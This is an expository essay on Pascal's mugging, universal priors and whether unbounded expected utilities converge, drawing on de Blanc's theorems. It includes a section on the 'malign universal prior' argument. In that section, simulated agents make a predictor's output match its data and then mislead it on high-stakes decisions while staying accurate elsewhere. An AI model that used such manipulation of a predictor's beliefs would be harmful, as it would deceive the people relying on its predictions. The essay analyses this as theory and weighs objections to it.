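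Two commenters under *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* relied on this distinction when arguing about whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. Another participant had put the probability of that at no more than 1 in 3 × 10^22. komponisto asked the blogger Scott Alexander how low a probability he would ever assign, and Alexander answered that it depends on the event. If a program picked an atom at random from the whole universe, he would put the probability of it picking one particular phosphorus atom on his fingertip far below 1 in 3 × 10^22. Destroying the Earth is a simpler event, because any big enough burst of energy would do it.

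The commenter steven0461 objected to people who said that the collider was as likely to produce dragons as to end the world, because dragons require a precise arrangement of matter, while the end of the world is a "convergent result" of any event that upsets the physical order badly enough. This doesn't make the collider dangerous, and both commenters thought the risk extremely small. Similarly, a long address for a flip makes a particular disaster improbable without making disasters of that kind as a whole equally improbable.

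Wei Dai had given a purer example in the same thread. A stranger says that another simulation contains 3↑↑↑↑3 identical copies of a utopian planet and as many copies of a slightly worse planet. Pressing a button turns X of the utopian planets into the worse kind, where X is a random number with 10^100 digits. An exact description of the result has to include X, so pressing the button adds roughly 10^100 bits to that simulation's complexity.

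The probability of any particular X is about 1 in 10^(10^100), which nearly offsets the loss of X planets. But if the button works, some number of that size is certain to come up, so the expected loss is enormous. A button that changed every utopian planet could be described without X, so the larger change would have a much shorter description. komponisto accepted that a more harmful change can be simpler to describe. He agreed that changing 3↑↑↑3 planets would be worse than changing X of them, although 3↑↑↑3 takes far fewer bits to specify.

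A world can also have many flips. Suppose every cell in the cube has a chance of 1 in 10^100 of flipping at each step. Someone who watched a trillion cells for a trillion steps would almost certainly never see a flip, but the whole history would contain about 2.6 × 10^20 of them. A program for such a world needs only the error rate and a supply of random input bits, not a list of addresses.

Past experience gives some evidence against flips of this kind. A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* listed signs that a chain of reasoning no longer matches reality, and one of them was a tiny cause with a catastrophic effect. The commenter asked why, if such things could happen, one had not happened already. A long past without such catastrophes is good evidence against flips that are both frequent and ruinous, but not against a flip whose trigger has never occurred.

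### How far a flip spreads

The figures for the cube assumed that a flip can affect most of the world, but whether it can depends on the world's laws. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which the same rule determines each cell's next state from only its own current state and those of its neighbours. In a single row, where a cell's neighbours are the cells directly to its left and right, a flip can affect at most 3 cells after one step, 5 after two and 2t + 1 after t. On a square grid where diagonal cells also count as neighbours, the limit is (2t + 1)^2, and in three dimensions it is (2t + 1)^3. This is called polynomial growth because the limit grows as a fixed power of t. After a million steps in three dimensions, a flip can have affected at most about 8 × 10^18 cells.

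If the cube follows a rule of this kind, a flip at its centre on the first step can reach the faces after about 2^99 steps, which is half of the available time. Over the whole run, the flip can affect five eighths of all the cell-steps. A flip in a corner on the first step can affect a quarter of them. For flips near the beginning, 2^340 is therefore right to within a factor of about four, as long as the change spreads as fast as the rule allows and affects everything within reach. A flip on the last step changes only one cell-step, although its arbitrary address is just as long.

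A change may also spread much less than it could. Suppose each cell in a row becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. If one cell is flipped at the start, 1,024 of the 2,047 cells within its reach differ after 1,023 steps, but only 2 cells differ one step later. The cells that differ follow the pattern of odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, where some rows have almost no odd numbers. Under a rule that sets every cell to 0, the difference disappears after one step.

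In a cellular automaton, a change has no effect on cells it can't have reached yet, and it can alter a cell at the edge of its reach as completely as the cell where it started. Cellular automata therefore don't have to fit another commenter's suggestion under *Pascal's Mugging* that every event affects everything else in existence, and that the effect gets smaller with each degree of separation.

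A speed limit of this kind doesn't restore cancellation in size, because a huge number of steps can have a short description. Suppose a world starts from a short seed and runs for 3↑↑↑3 steps. "The centre cell, at the first step" takes only a few bits to specify, and flipping that cell may eventually affect more than 3↑↑↑3 cells. The speed limit bounds the effect by a power of the running time, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time.

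### Changing the program's text

A flip can also change a program's text rather than its state. Suppose a program simulates 3↑↑3 lives, or about 7.6 trillion, and stores the number of arrows, two, in binary as 10. Flipping the last bit gives 11, or three, and the program now simulates 3↑↑↑3 lives. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the address of that bit takes about 10 bits. The length of the address depends on the length of the program, but the size of the effect is not limited by the size of the original computation or by how fast changes spread inside it.

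No computable formula based on a program's length can limit how much flipping one bit can change its output. For example, a program's first bit might decide whether it prints the number 1 or runs the rest of its text. Flipping that bit can change the output from 1 to the largest number that any program as long as the rest of the text can print.

The laws of a cellular automaton can also be written as text. If each cell's next state depends on the block of 27 cells centered on it, the rule is a table with 2^27 entries, or about 134 million, and specifying one entry takes 27 bits. One entry gives the next state of an empty cell in empty surroundings. Changing it from 0 to 1 fills every empty region of the cube at the next step, whereas a change to a single cell would take at least 2^99 steps to affect every part of the cube.

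Changing a program's text before it runs needn't make the description longer. Two programs that differ in one bit have the same length, so if both run, they have the same weight. A prior that includes the program with two arrows also includes the one with three, without anyone intervening from outside. The address of the change adds length only if the computation must start as one program and become the other partway through, for example because everything observed so far fits the version with two arrows.

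### Large effects and wanted effects

A flip may change an enormous number of cells without making the world any better or worse. Nudging one molecule in a box of gas would soon alter the paths of all the others through collisions, but nobody would care about the difference. The estimates for the cube assumed that one unit of utility depends on each cell-step, so the product would be much smaller for a flip that mostly rearranges gas.

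Even when flipping a bit has a large effect, that effect may be unwanted. Flipping the bit again undoes the change, so if a flip turns history A into history B, the same flip turns B into A. Someone who considered A and B equally likely starting points would therefore expect the flip to help as often as it harms, and by the same amount.

This symmetry fails if one starting point is more likely than the other. Most random changes to a working program or a healthy organism do damage, because far more arrangements fail than work. An unguided flip probably does harm on average in a world that is already going well, though it might do good in a very bad one. In either case, aiming for a good result requires something that compares possible flips and chooses among them.

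A single flip can change most of the world, but it gives very little control over the result because the number of possible flips is limited. Suppose the goal is to give a thousand particular cells chosen values at the end of the cube's history, and each possible flip sets each of those cells as if by coin toss. A given flip then succeeds with probability 2^-1000. With 2^400 flips to choose from, the chance that even one succeeds is about 2^-600. Three flips allow almost 2^1200 combinations, so at least one would almost certainly succeed, but their coordinates take about 1,200 bits to write down.

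A less precise goal needs much less selection. If half of the flips that reach a population help it, trying a few short rules should be enough to find one that leads to a helpful flip. Describing a very large gain or loss may therefore take hardly more bits than describing a very large change. The same holds in the drowning-child example, where the harmful line of code and the helpful one are equally long.

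Favouring one direction requires a process that selects for it, but W doesn't have to contain an explicit search. If its laws produce creatures with goals of their own, those creatures can predict the results of different changes and choose between them, and W needs no extra bits for this.

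## When the short program contains agents who try to sway the prior

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that creatures inside a short program might use their control over its history to influence someone outside it. Anyone who predicts with the universal prior relies on what short programs output, and some of those programs may simulate universes with intelligent life. If the inhabitants realized this, they could try to make their universe's output match the data the person is predicting, then change that output just before an important decision. This would alter the probabilities themselves, which raises a new problem for the idea that low probability and high utility cancel out.

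To predict the next bit of a sequence, one keeps only the programs whose output starts with the bits seen so far, then compares the total weight of those that continue with 0 to the total weight of those that continue with 1. In Christiano's example, the bits come from a camera connected to an AI, and people use the predictions to make decisions with large economic consequences.

The program that ought to do the predicting simulates our universe and reads off what the camera records. This is the intended hypothesis, and I is its length in bits. It has to specify our universe's laws and starting state, as well as the camera's address. The address takes many bits because the program has to pick out one planet, then one sensor, and then perhaps the magnetisation of tiny patches on a moving hard disk. Simulating only the Earth would take a much longer program than simulating the whole universe.

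### What the agents' hypothesis costs

The rival hypothesis simulates a different universe, V, and reads bits from some simple place in it. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), which restates and extends Christiano's argument, shows how a universe's inhabitants could affect the output of such a program. Suppose a program simulates our universe and, every hour from 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. We could control its output by moving iron. That program is long, so it has little weight. Agents who wanted influence would therefore look for places that a much shorter rule would read from.

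Xu estimates how many bytes it takes to specify V using Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid whose cells are either alive or dead. People who compete to write the shortest programs have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language, and a friend of Xu's thinks the shortest version contains about 4 bytes of real information. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 for a rule such as "read this cell every N steps". He rounds the total to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate, since nobody has shown that any pattern that small leads to intelligent life.

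The inhabitants also have to choose to try to sway the prior. If the chance that they do is one in a thousand, this adds only about 10 bits. Let o be the total number of extra bits needed to specify V, the rule for reading its output, and the inhabitants' willingness to take part.

They also have to divide their effort among many possible users. Let x be the string of bits that the camera produces, and let q(x) be the share of their effort that goes into imitating it. Their contribution to the weight of x is about 2^-o × q(x), and the intended hypothesis contributes 2^-I. The agents' contribution is larger if

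o + log2(1/q(x)) < I.

If the agents spread their effort over every possible data stream in the same proportions as the prior, q(x) would be about 2^-I and they would lose by o bits. So they have to be selective. They have no reason to imitate data from inside a star or a dust cloud, because nobody there acts on predictions. Suppose the streams worth influencing make up a fraction 2^-s of the prior's weight, and the agents divide their effort among those alone. Then q(x) rises to 2^(s−I), and the condition becomes

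s > o.

Both hypotheses include the bits needed to locate the camera, so those bits cancel in the comparison. The agents' hypothesis gets more prior weight if the bits they save by ignoring unimportant data exceed the bits needed to describe their universe and what they do there.

Cole Wyeth, who had been sceptical of the argument, explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) why this gives the agents an advantage. The hypotheses in the universal prior are about a string of bits, and they don't assume that someone is using a computer to predict it. The intended hypothesis therefore has to use bits to specify that the data come from a sensor rather than a dust cloud, although anyone using the prior already knows this. The agents take this knowledge into account when they choose their targets.

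Xu's figures show that the size of s is uncertain. The agents would aim at users whose universal machine gives V a short description, and Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a machine. Targeting only those universes saves 20 to 30 bits. Ignoring all but the most important thousandth of decisions saves another 10. The total of 30 to 40 bits is well below the 128 for V, so most of s would have to come from ignoring places where nobody uses such a prior.

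Xu thinks it takes at least a million bytes (eight million bits) to specify that someone is using this prior, on a particular machine, to make an important decision. If even a small part of that counts towards s, the agents win easily. But much of the information might be needed to distinguish one important decision from another, which the agents also have to do. Christiano was more confident than these figures suggest, and thought that such agents might have more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight of all programs that do anything interesting, which corresponds to an overhead of only 20 to 30 bits.

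If the argument is right, a hypothesis's probability can depend on what is at stake. Suppose the agents divide their effort in proportion to the importance of each decision. A decision that matters a thousand times as much then gets a thousand times the share, which makes the agents' hypothesis about 10 bits more probable. Its probability therefore rises with the stakes instead of falling, though it can't exceed 2^-o because the shares can't add up to more than 1. So one can't calculate the probability first and then multiply it by the stakes as if the two were unrelated.

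### Reaching an output they cannot see

Nothing in the simulated universe depends on what V prints, so its inhabitants can't run an experiment to learn which events it records. For every program that prints 1 when some event happens, an equally long one prints 0 for the same event. It seems that opposite effects must offset each other here, and Christiano agrees that the inhabitants can't make the output more likely to begin with 1.

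But the agents can aim at a longer string. Suppose the camera has produced x and they want the user to expect a 1 next. They send x followed by 1, perhaps as pulses of light at two frequencies. A program that reads the two frequencies the wrong way round outputs the reverse of x in every digit, so it fails to match the camera's first bit and is ruled out. Only programs that read the message correctly remain when the user makes the decision. The symmetry between the two readings adds a single bit to the agents' program, and the intended hypothesis also has to specify how the camera's signals become zeros and ones.

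A simple rule for reading V might start long before life appears there, and then the agents would not control the early output. Xu answers that a rule can start at a later step whose number is large but easy to describe, and that the intended hypothesis needs a late starting point too. But few late times have short descriptions, and Wyeth reports Abram Demski's objection that the agents might need one that takes many bits to specify. Christiano expects the agents to use many places at once, for instance by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or running experiments at energies that never occur naturally.

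The agents choose when to switch from correct predictions to misleading ones, so the program needs no extra bits to specify the moment. If the switch were written into the program instead, those bits would make it longer than a program that always predicts correctly.

But a simpler rival program could search for data that someone uses in an important decision, output those data without simulating any agents who want to interfere, and still save the same s bits. Wyeth notes that a program containing a definition of intelligence can use it to point to the user directly, which is simpler than going through another universe. The agents' hypothesis has an advantage only if evolving intelligence takes fewer bits than defining it. Christiano thinks it does, because describing a version of the prior in the prior's own language usually takes far more bits than describing the simplest universes that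 contain life. Nobody can calculate which takes fewer bits, and a difference of a few dozen would decide the question.

### Can they predict the user?

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). No program can calculate the universal prior exactly, so agents inside a program can only simulate people who use a computable substitute. For practical purposes, such people would probably choose a substitute that favours fast programs, and it would give little weight to a program that has to run a whole universe first. So although the agents could influence the universal prior, they would probably have little influence over the people they can simulate.

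Simulation also involves a delay. A simulated user would be running many programs, including the one for the agents' own universe. This inner copy would run much more slowly than the original, because the simulation also has to compute the user's galaxies and all the other programs. By the time the copy reached the moment when the user reads a bit, the agents would be long past that moment in their own history and could no longer change it.

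A commenter replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will judge the panel's advice without building a second government. nostalgebraist answered that rough reasoning may not work in a self-referential problem like this one, because a very small error can change the whole result. He compared such an error to leaving out the thin layer of air around an aeroplane wing, which engineers have to include when they calculate the forces on the wing even though it takes up almost no space.

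Users could also make their choice of universal machine harder to predict. Xu suggests basing it on precise details of history, which agents would have to reproduce to find out which version of the prior someone is using. Agents who couldn't do this would lose the 20 to 30 bits they save by aiming at favourable machines.

### How much influence is left

If the intended program matches the data perfectly, agents can't mislead a user forever. Each time the user gives at least half of the remaining weight to a wrong prediction, the next bit eliminates every program that made it, so the total weight at least halves. The total starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2^-I, because the intended program always survives. The user can therefore make at most I such mistakes.

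With an I of eight million bits, that still allows eight million mistakes, and the agents may need only one. A reviewer commenting under Xu's article argued that enough data would remove the agents' influence before anyone relied on the predictions, at least in worlds that a program can simulate and that the predictions don't affect. Another commenter answered that the agents could be accurate everywhere except on important decisions where the user never learns the right answer.

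Different groups of agents may also want opposite things from the same decision. Xu imagines a hundred universes with equal influence and conflicting aims, and suggests that each could act with a probability of 1%, which would give each a hundredth of the gains on average. A group can act this rarely and still keep most of its influence. If its hypothesis has 1,000 times the weight of the intended one, it has about 99.9% of their combined weight. Christiano points out that halving the group's chance of acting still leaves it with 99.8%. At a 1% chance it would have about 91%. A group with only a small initial advantage would lose it by acting so rarely, and Xu adds that some agents might prefer to use their computing power for other things they value.

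The agents might instead run copies of the user's whole world and interfere with those. Wyeth quotes Wei Dai's argument about this case, which assumes that both universes have the same laws. The program for the real world consists of the laws, our starting state and a pointer to our planet. The program for a copy consists of the laws, the agents' starting state and a pointer to the simulation. The agents' technology develops from their starting state, so it adds nothing to the program's length, and the two programs could be about equally long. Wei Dai concludes that if the agents run a trillion copies, the copies will far outweigh the original.

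According to a reply under Wyeth's post, a trillion copies don't have a trillion times the weight of one. A program has to specify which copy it reads from, and picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits. This makes each copy's weight about a trillion times smaller, so together they weigh roughly as much as a single copy would. Extra copies add weight only if short rules can pick out many of them.

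### Not only this prior

The argument may apply to anyone who takes simulations seriously. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), says that it doesn't depend on the universal prior. He imagines people asking an honest, superintelligent AI whether going to war with neighbouring aliens or accepting their demands is more likely to satisfy the president ten years later. Ordinary reasoning favours war. But the AI also considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that minds like its own may exist mostly in simulations. If the AI concludes that it is in a simulation, its best prediction depends on what the people running the simulation want the president to say.

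*Some problems with making induction benign* extends the worry to neural networks large enough to simulate the Game of Life. It also considers changing the prior to account for the fact that someone is using it to predict. This would remove the advantage that Wyeth describes, but other civilisations could still simulate the people who use the changed prior.

Wyeth now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice. For agents to sway the prior, their universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early, provide a great deal of computing power and contain creatures who care about other universes. One commenter expects that an attempt to state this precisely would fail on one of these conditions. Under Xu's post, a commenter who defends the argument also doubts that it will matter much in realistic cases. That commenter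 thinks the underlying danger is being much less capable than the agents your own hypotheses describe, which would be worth avoiding for other reasons too.

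## Whether the total expected utility converges

Even if no agents try to sway the prior, anyone who ranks acts by expected utility has to add up infinitely many terms, one for each program, each a probability multiplied by a utility. An infinite sum converges if its running total approaches some number, which can happen only if the terms shrink towards zero. If the sum for an act doesn't converge, the act has no usable expected utility to compare with that of another act.

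### A sum that explodes at its fifth term

Let hypothesis k be that the world will contain 2↑↑k happy lives, each worth one unit of utility, where 2↑↑k is a tower of k twos. Suppose its program needs 300 bits for everything except k, and about 2 log2 k bits for k itself. Its weight is then 2^-300/k². The weights cause no trouble on their own, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … comes to only about 1.64. Multiplying each weight by the utility gives these products:

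| k | Utility | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2^-300 | 2^-299 |
| 2 | 4 | 2^-302 | 2^-300 |
| 3 | 16 | about 2^-303 | about 2^-299 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2^-304 | 2^-288 |
| 5 | 2^65,536 | about 2^-305 | about 2^65,231 |

The fourth product is about 2 × 10^-87, which is negligible. The fifth has 19,637 digits, although its program is less than one bit longer by this count. The number of digits in the sixth itself has more than 19,000 digits. As with complicated human values, a larger fixed number of bits only delays this rapid growth.

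Hypotheses like these can fit everything a person has observed. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, an online draft, describes a program that contains all of someone's past observations, reproduces them, and then simulates a long happy life m↑↑↑m times. Everything except m takes a fixed number of bits, C. The draft gives these programs weights of (2^-C)/m. That can't be quite right, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while the total weight of self-delimiting programs must be finite. Allowing 2 log2 m bits for m, as in the table, corrects this, but the expected utility still diverges.

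### Why no computable penalty is harsh enough

A harsher penalty would make the sum converge for the family in the table. If hypothesis k had weight 1/(2↑↑k)², the products would add up to about 0.81. But the mathematician Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that no computable penalty makes the sum converge for every such family.

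In his model, an agent puts a number representing an act into an unknown environment and gets back a number representing the result. The agent has tried finitely many acts, and its hypotheses include every computable function that matches the results so far. All programs appear in one numbered list, so each of these functions has at least one number.

The prior has to give every such function a positive probability. There also has to be a computable, positive function p̄ such that if program n is one of the hypotheses, its probability is at least p̄(n). The prior itself needn't be computable. Solomonoff's universal prior isn't, but it meets this condition. Specifying program n by its number takes at most about 2 log2 n bits plus a constant, so the program's weight is at least some constant divided by n².

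The utility function U assigns a number to each result. For every result, |U| must be at least as large as |Ū|, where Ū is some computable function and |Ū| has no upper limit. Because the condition uses absolute values, huge losses can satisfy it as well as huge gains.

Let a be an act that the agent hasn't tried, and let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs returns for a, ignoring programs that never return anything. De Blanc shows that, for every computable function f, B(x) is greater than f(x) for infinitely many x. If B(x) were greater than f(x) for only finitely many x, adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F that was greater than B everywhere.

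Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem makes this impossible. It implies that a program can use its own number in its calculations, so for some m, program m returns F(m) whatever the input. B(m) is at least as large as anything program m returns for a, so it is at least F(m). This contradicts the assumption that F is greater than B everywhere.

B resembles the busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. One version of that function gives the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before it halts. No program can compute it, because anyone who knew this limit could tell whether a machine ever halts by running it for that many steps. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) notes that the busy beaver function grows faster than any iterated exponential. Radó also proved that it eventually exceeds every computable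 function and stays larger. The result for B is weaker, but the proof only needs B to be larger infinitely often.

The largest number that an n-bit program can print grows with n at a busy-beaver rate, while the program's weight falls only as 2^-n.

De Blanc then turns these large numbers into large utilities by constructing a new function for each program n. For acts that the agent has already tried, the function returns the known results. For any other act a, it runs program n on a, calls the answer N, and goes through the possible results in order until it finds one where |Ū| is at least N. Such a result exists because |Ū| has no upper limit. This is Wei Dai's search for an extreme outcome, modified to agree with the agent's observations.

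Let G(n) be the number of the program for this new function. G is computable because the same recipe converts any program n into program G(n). For a given j, let u be the program among the first j that returns the largest number, B(j), for a. The hypothesis built from u then has a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value and a probability of at least p̄(G(u)).

Finally, let q(j) be the largest value of 1/p̄(G(n)) for n up to j, rounded up. This function is computable, so B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. For each of those,

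|utility| ≥ B(j) ≥ q(j) ≥ 1/p̄(G(u)) ≥ 1/probability.

The probability times the utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute value. Because B(j) grows without limit and each hypothesis has only one utility for a, infinitely many different hypotheses must have products this large. The sum of the products can't converge, whatever their signs.

The recursion theorem also gives a shorter proof and makes it clearer why a harsher penalty doesn't help. A program can calculate the lower bound on its own probability, then search for a result whose utility is larger than the reciprocal of that bound. If the bound is one in 10^100, the utility is more than 10^100. A harsher computable penalty lowers the bound, but the program then finds a result with a utility large enough to make up for it. Adding 1, 2, 3 and so on to the target gives infinitely many such hypotheses.

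An unbounded, computable utility function can serve as its own Ū, so its expected utilities diverge. If |U| is at most some number M, the sum converges, and its absolute value is at most M because the probabilities add up to at most 1. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded. It must be bounded both above and below, because expected utilities also diverge when gains are limited but losses are not.

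Diminishing returns don't help either, unless utility has an upper limit. Taking the logarithm of the number of lives in the table removes one two from each tower, so the terms become enormous at the sixth instead of the fifth. An extremely slow utility function might count the levels, so that a tower of k twos was worth k. The product for hypothesis k would then be 2^-300/k. Each product is tiny, but their sum grows without limit. So the total can diverge even when low probability offsets high utility for every hypothesis in a family.

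Under this slow utility function, the total would need about e^(2^300) terms to reach 1. A faster-growing family needs far fewer. If hypothesis k involves 2↑↑↑k lives instead, the number of lives in the fifth hypothesis is a tower of 2s with 2↑↑65,536 levels. Its utility is therefore 2↑↑65,536, and the product of its probability and utility is again enormous.

### Repeated choices

The 2007 model evaluates a single act. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts forever. After each action, the environment returns a perception, which can depend on all the actions so far. The agent compares policies, which are rules for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened. The utility function applies to the whole infinite sequence of perceptions.

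No program can read an infinite sequence to the end, so this version needs a different condition on utility. Some program must be able to take certain finite beginnings and compute, for each, a minimum utility that holds however the sequence continues. These minimums must have no upper limit. De Blanc calls such a utility function computably unbounded from above.

For example, suppose a screen shows a 0 or a 1 at every step, and the utility is the number of 1s before the first 0, or zero if no 0 ever appears. A thousand 1s followed by a 0 guarantee a utility of 1,000, so the condition holds until the first 0 appears.

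For any number N, the proof searches for a beginning of a perception sequence that guarantees a utility of at least N. The search alternates among all possible beginnings, running each calculation for more and more steps, so one that never finishes can't block the rest. The proof constructs an environment that produces the beginning it found, which includes everything the agent has already perceived, and then repeats a single perception forever. Since this environment is certain to produce the agent's past perceptions, updating on them by Bayes' rule can't make it less probable than it was at the start, so gathering more data doesn't solve the problem.

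If utility is computably unbounded from above, every policy's expected utility is either plus infinity or undefined. It is plus infinity if the gains add up to infinity and the losses have a finite total. If both totals are infinite, the expected utility is undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no value. If utility is computably unbounded both from above and from below, every policy's expected utility is undefined. Plus infinity for every policy would be no more useful, because it wouldn't favour any of them.

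De Blanc illustrates the assumptions with a prior that gives the i-th program a weight of 2^-i. The theorem applies to this prior even though its penalty is much harsher than the usual one. In a list ordered by length, the thousandth program has only about ten bits, but this prior gives it a weight of 2^-1000.

De Blanc questions defining utility by perceptions, which he compares to caring about how you perceive your family and friends rather than about the people themselves. A commenter on a later forum post argued that the distinction makes no difference, because an agent has only its perceptions to go on and can give each sequence of perceptions the average utility of the outcomes consistent with it. But if utility has no limit, that average may not exist.

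The issue doesn't arise for the program that simulates m↑↑↑m happy lives, because its utility depends on what it computes, whether or not anyone outside the simulation perceives those lives. So the sum can diverge even for someone who cares about the world itself.

### Comparing two acts

A choice between two acts depends only on the expected difference in utility between them, and neither proof shows that this difference is undefined. The hypotheses in the 2007 proof return the same result for every act the agent hasn't tried, and the environments in the 2009 proof ignore the agent's actions. Two untried acts, such as paying the stranger and refusing, therefore have the same utility under each of these hypotheses. The sum of the differences, taken one hypothesis at a time, might converge even though the expected utility of each act doesn't.

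A small change to the 2007 construction makes the differences diverge as well. The new function returns the high-utility result only for act a, and returns one ordinary result with utility v for every other untried act. This makes the program longer by an amount that doesn't depend on the size of the utility. The function still matches the data, so it is one of the agent's hypotheses. If the search looks for a result where |Ū| is at least N + |v|, the utility of a differs from that of any other untried act by at least N. The rest of the proof works as before, and infinitely many differences, multiplied by their probabilities, are at least 1 in absolute value.

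The same change works for the towers in the table. Suppose the 2↑↑k lives exist only if the person pays the stranger, and specifying this trigger takes another 20 bits. The fifth term in the comparison between paying and refusing is then about 2^65,211.

If refusing has the better outcome under some of these hypotheses, the comparison can keep reversing. Suppose paying creates the lives when k is odd, and refusing creates them when k is even. After five terms, the running total favours paying by about 2^65,211. The sixth term favours refusing by vastly more, and each later term reverses the total again. The reversals would stop only if each hypothesis were paired with an equally probable opposite, which the theorem's assumptions don't guarantee.

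In the 2007 model, an act that the agent has already tried has a definite value, because it has the same known result under every hypothesis. This could be a reason to stick to familiar acts in that model, but not in the 2009 model, where the same action can have a different result the next time.

### What escapes the theorem

De Blanc says the simplest way to guarantee convergence is to use a bounded utility function. The usual models of universal artificial intelligence already do this. The best known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which gives each computable environment a weight of about 2^-K and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. In Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a doctoral thesis on such agents, the assumptions about rewards keep the value of every policy between 0 and 1. The expected values converge because of this limit,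 not because the complexity penalty outweighs large rewards.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let AIXI pursue a much wider range of goals but require the utility function to be continuous, so two histories that agree for long enough must have almost equal utilities. They also assume that the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step. Together, these conditions make the utility function bounded.

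To see why, suppose that utility were unbounded. There are finitely many possible first steps, so for at least one of them, utility is unbounded among the histories that begin with it. The same reasoning applies to the second step, the third and so on. Following these steps forever gives an infinite history. However long a beginning we take from this history, some histories that share it have utilities far from this one's, so the utility function isn't continuous.

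De Blanc calls a utility function on infinite sequences computable if longer initial segments of a sequence determine its value ever more precisely. Such a function is continuous, so it is bounded if there are only finitely many possible perceptions at each step. The utility function in the screen example can be unbounded because it isn't continuous. A million 1s followed by a 0 are worth a million, but an endless row of 1s is worth nothing. The 2009 theorem still applies to this function because it only requires utility to be computably unbounded.

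A bounded utility function doesn't guarantee that there is a best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the first step at which it presses a button. Its utility never exceeds 1, but it can always do better by waiting one more step, and if it waits forever it gets nothing.

Another option is to consider fewer hypotheses. *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a forum post, does this by accident. It gives hypothesis i a probability of 3/4^i and a utility of at most 2^i, so the expected utility is at most 3. The sum is correct, but deBlanc's theorem requires every computable function that matches the data to be a hypothesis. A commenter took one of the functions on the post's list and changed its results for untried acts. The altered function still matched the data but wasn't on the list, and the author accepted that the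 counterexample had failed.

It would have worked if the author had been free to give some possible worlds a probability of zero. One of the participants suggested doing this for hypotheses with nothing in their favour except that nobody has ruled them out, such as one in which the laws of physics hold on every day except 21 October 2011. That hypothesis describes a change to an otherwise ordinary computation, so excluding it would also exclude many of the interventions that allow large effects to be described briefly. But Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so someone who excluded a true hypothesis of this kind could not come to believe it, whatever they observed.

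Limiting the length of programs makes the sum finite but still allows very large utilities. With a limit of 400 bits, the family in the table includes every k up to 2^50. The last tower then has 2^50 levels, and the product of its probability and utility is larger than all the other products combined.

Another commenter on the post dismissed the problem as "fantasy mathematics" because little will matter after the universe runs down. Someone replied that if a calculation explodes at infinity, it may also explode at a point that people could actually reach. The table supports this reply, because the problem already appears with a program of about 305 bits. Our universe probably couldn't hold 2^65,536 lives, but ignoring the fifth term for that reason would require assigning a large enough world a probability below about 2^-65,536, which is lower than a 305-bit description justifies.

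Expected utility also converges for some uncomputable utility functions. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of what the agent perceives, which is unbounded but has a finite expected value under a prior of 2^-i. Its expected value may diverge under the standard prior, because Tadaki (2008) proved in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* that the sum of K(s) × 2^-K(s) over all finite strings s diverges.

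The remaining option is a prior with no computable lower bound. One participant in the forum discussion thought the theorem was easy to "oversell" because it depends on such a bound. The bound has to assign a number to every program, even though there is no general way to tell which programs will return a result. But any prior that penalises only length meets this requirement, because a program's length is known before it runs.

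A prior could instead penalize a program for what it does as well as for its length, by dividing its weight by the size of the utility it produces or by the time it takes to run. No computable function bounds either quantity for all programs that halt, so the theorem no longer applies.

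## Whether promised gains and losses offset each other

If every hypothesis on which paying the stranger saves lives had an equally probable opposite on which paying causes as many deaths, the terms in the comparison between paying and refusing would cancel in pairs, however large they were. A harsher prior would then be unnecessary. Tom McCabe, who wrote the comment about typing QWERTYUIOP, defended this view in a 2007 comment on *Pascal's Mugging*. He asked how a calculation that starts with no data could favour one side, given that we can't observe the lives at stake and so know nothing about how our acts might affect them.

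The forum user SilasBarta gave a fuller version in 2010, in the comments on *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*. It concerns elaborate conclusions reached without observation, such as "paying saves N lives". Reversing one predicate gives "paying kills N people", which should be just as complex because it has the same simulation, the same operator and the same N. If no evidence supports either version, their probabilities depend only on their complexity and are therefore equal. Another user, jimrandomh, had said that no rule gives statements with opposite utilities the same prior probability, unless someone adds one specifically to block such threats. SilasBarta answered that the rule follows from the theory of complexity itself.

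### How closely the probabilities agree

Let h be a hypothesis on which paying saves N lives, and let h′ be its mirror image, with the results of paying and refusing exchanged. A program for h′ can consist of the program for h and a short instruction to exchange the results. The same instruction also turns h′ back into h. If it takes c bits, then

|K(h) − K(h′)| ≤ c.

SilasBarta is therefore right that a reversal needs very few extra bits. But with c extra bits, one hypothesis could still be up to about 2^c times as probable as the other, which is about a million times if c is 20.

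The stakes multiply any remaining difference in probability. Suppose h has a probability of 2^-300, h′ takes one more bit and so has a probability of 2^-301, and N is 2^1000 lives. Then h adds 2^700 expected lives to the case for paying and h′ subtracts 2^699, which leaves 2^699, or about 2.6 × 10^210, in favour of paying.

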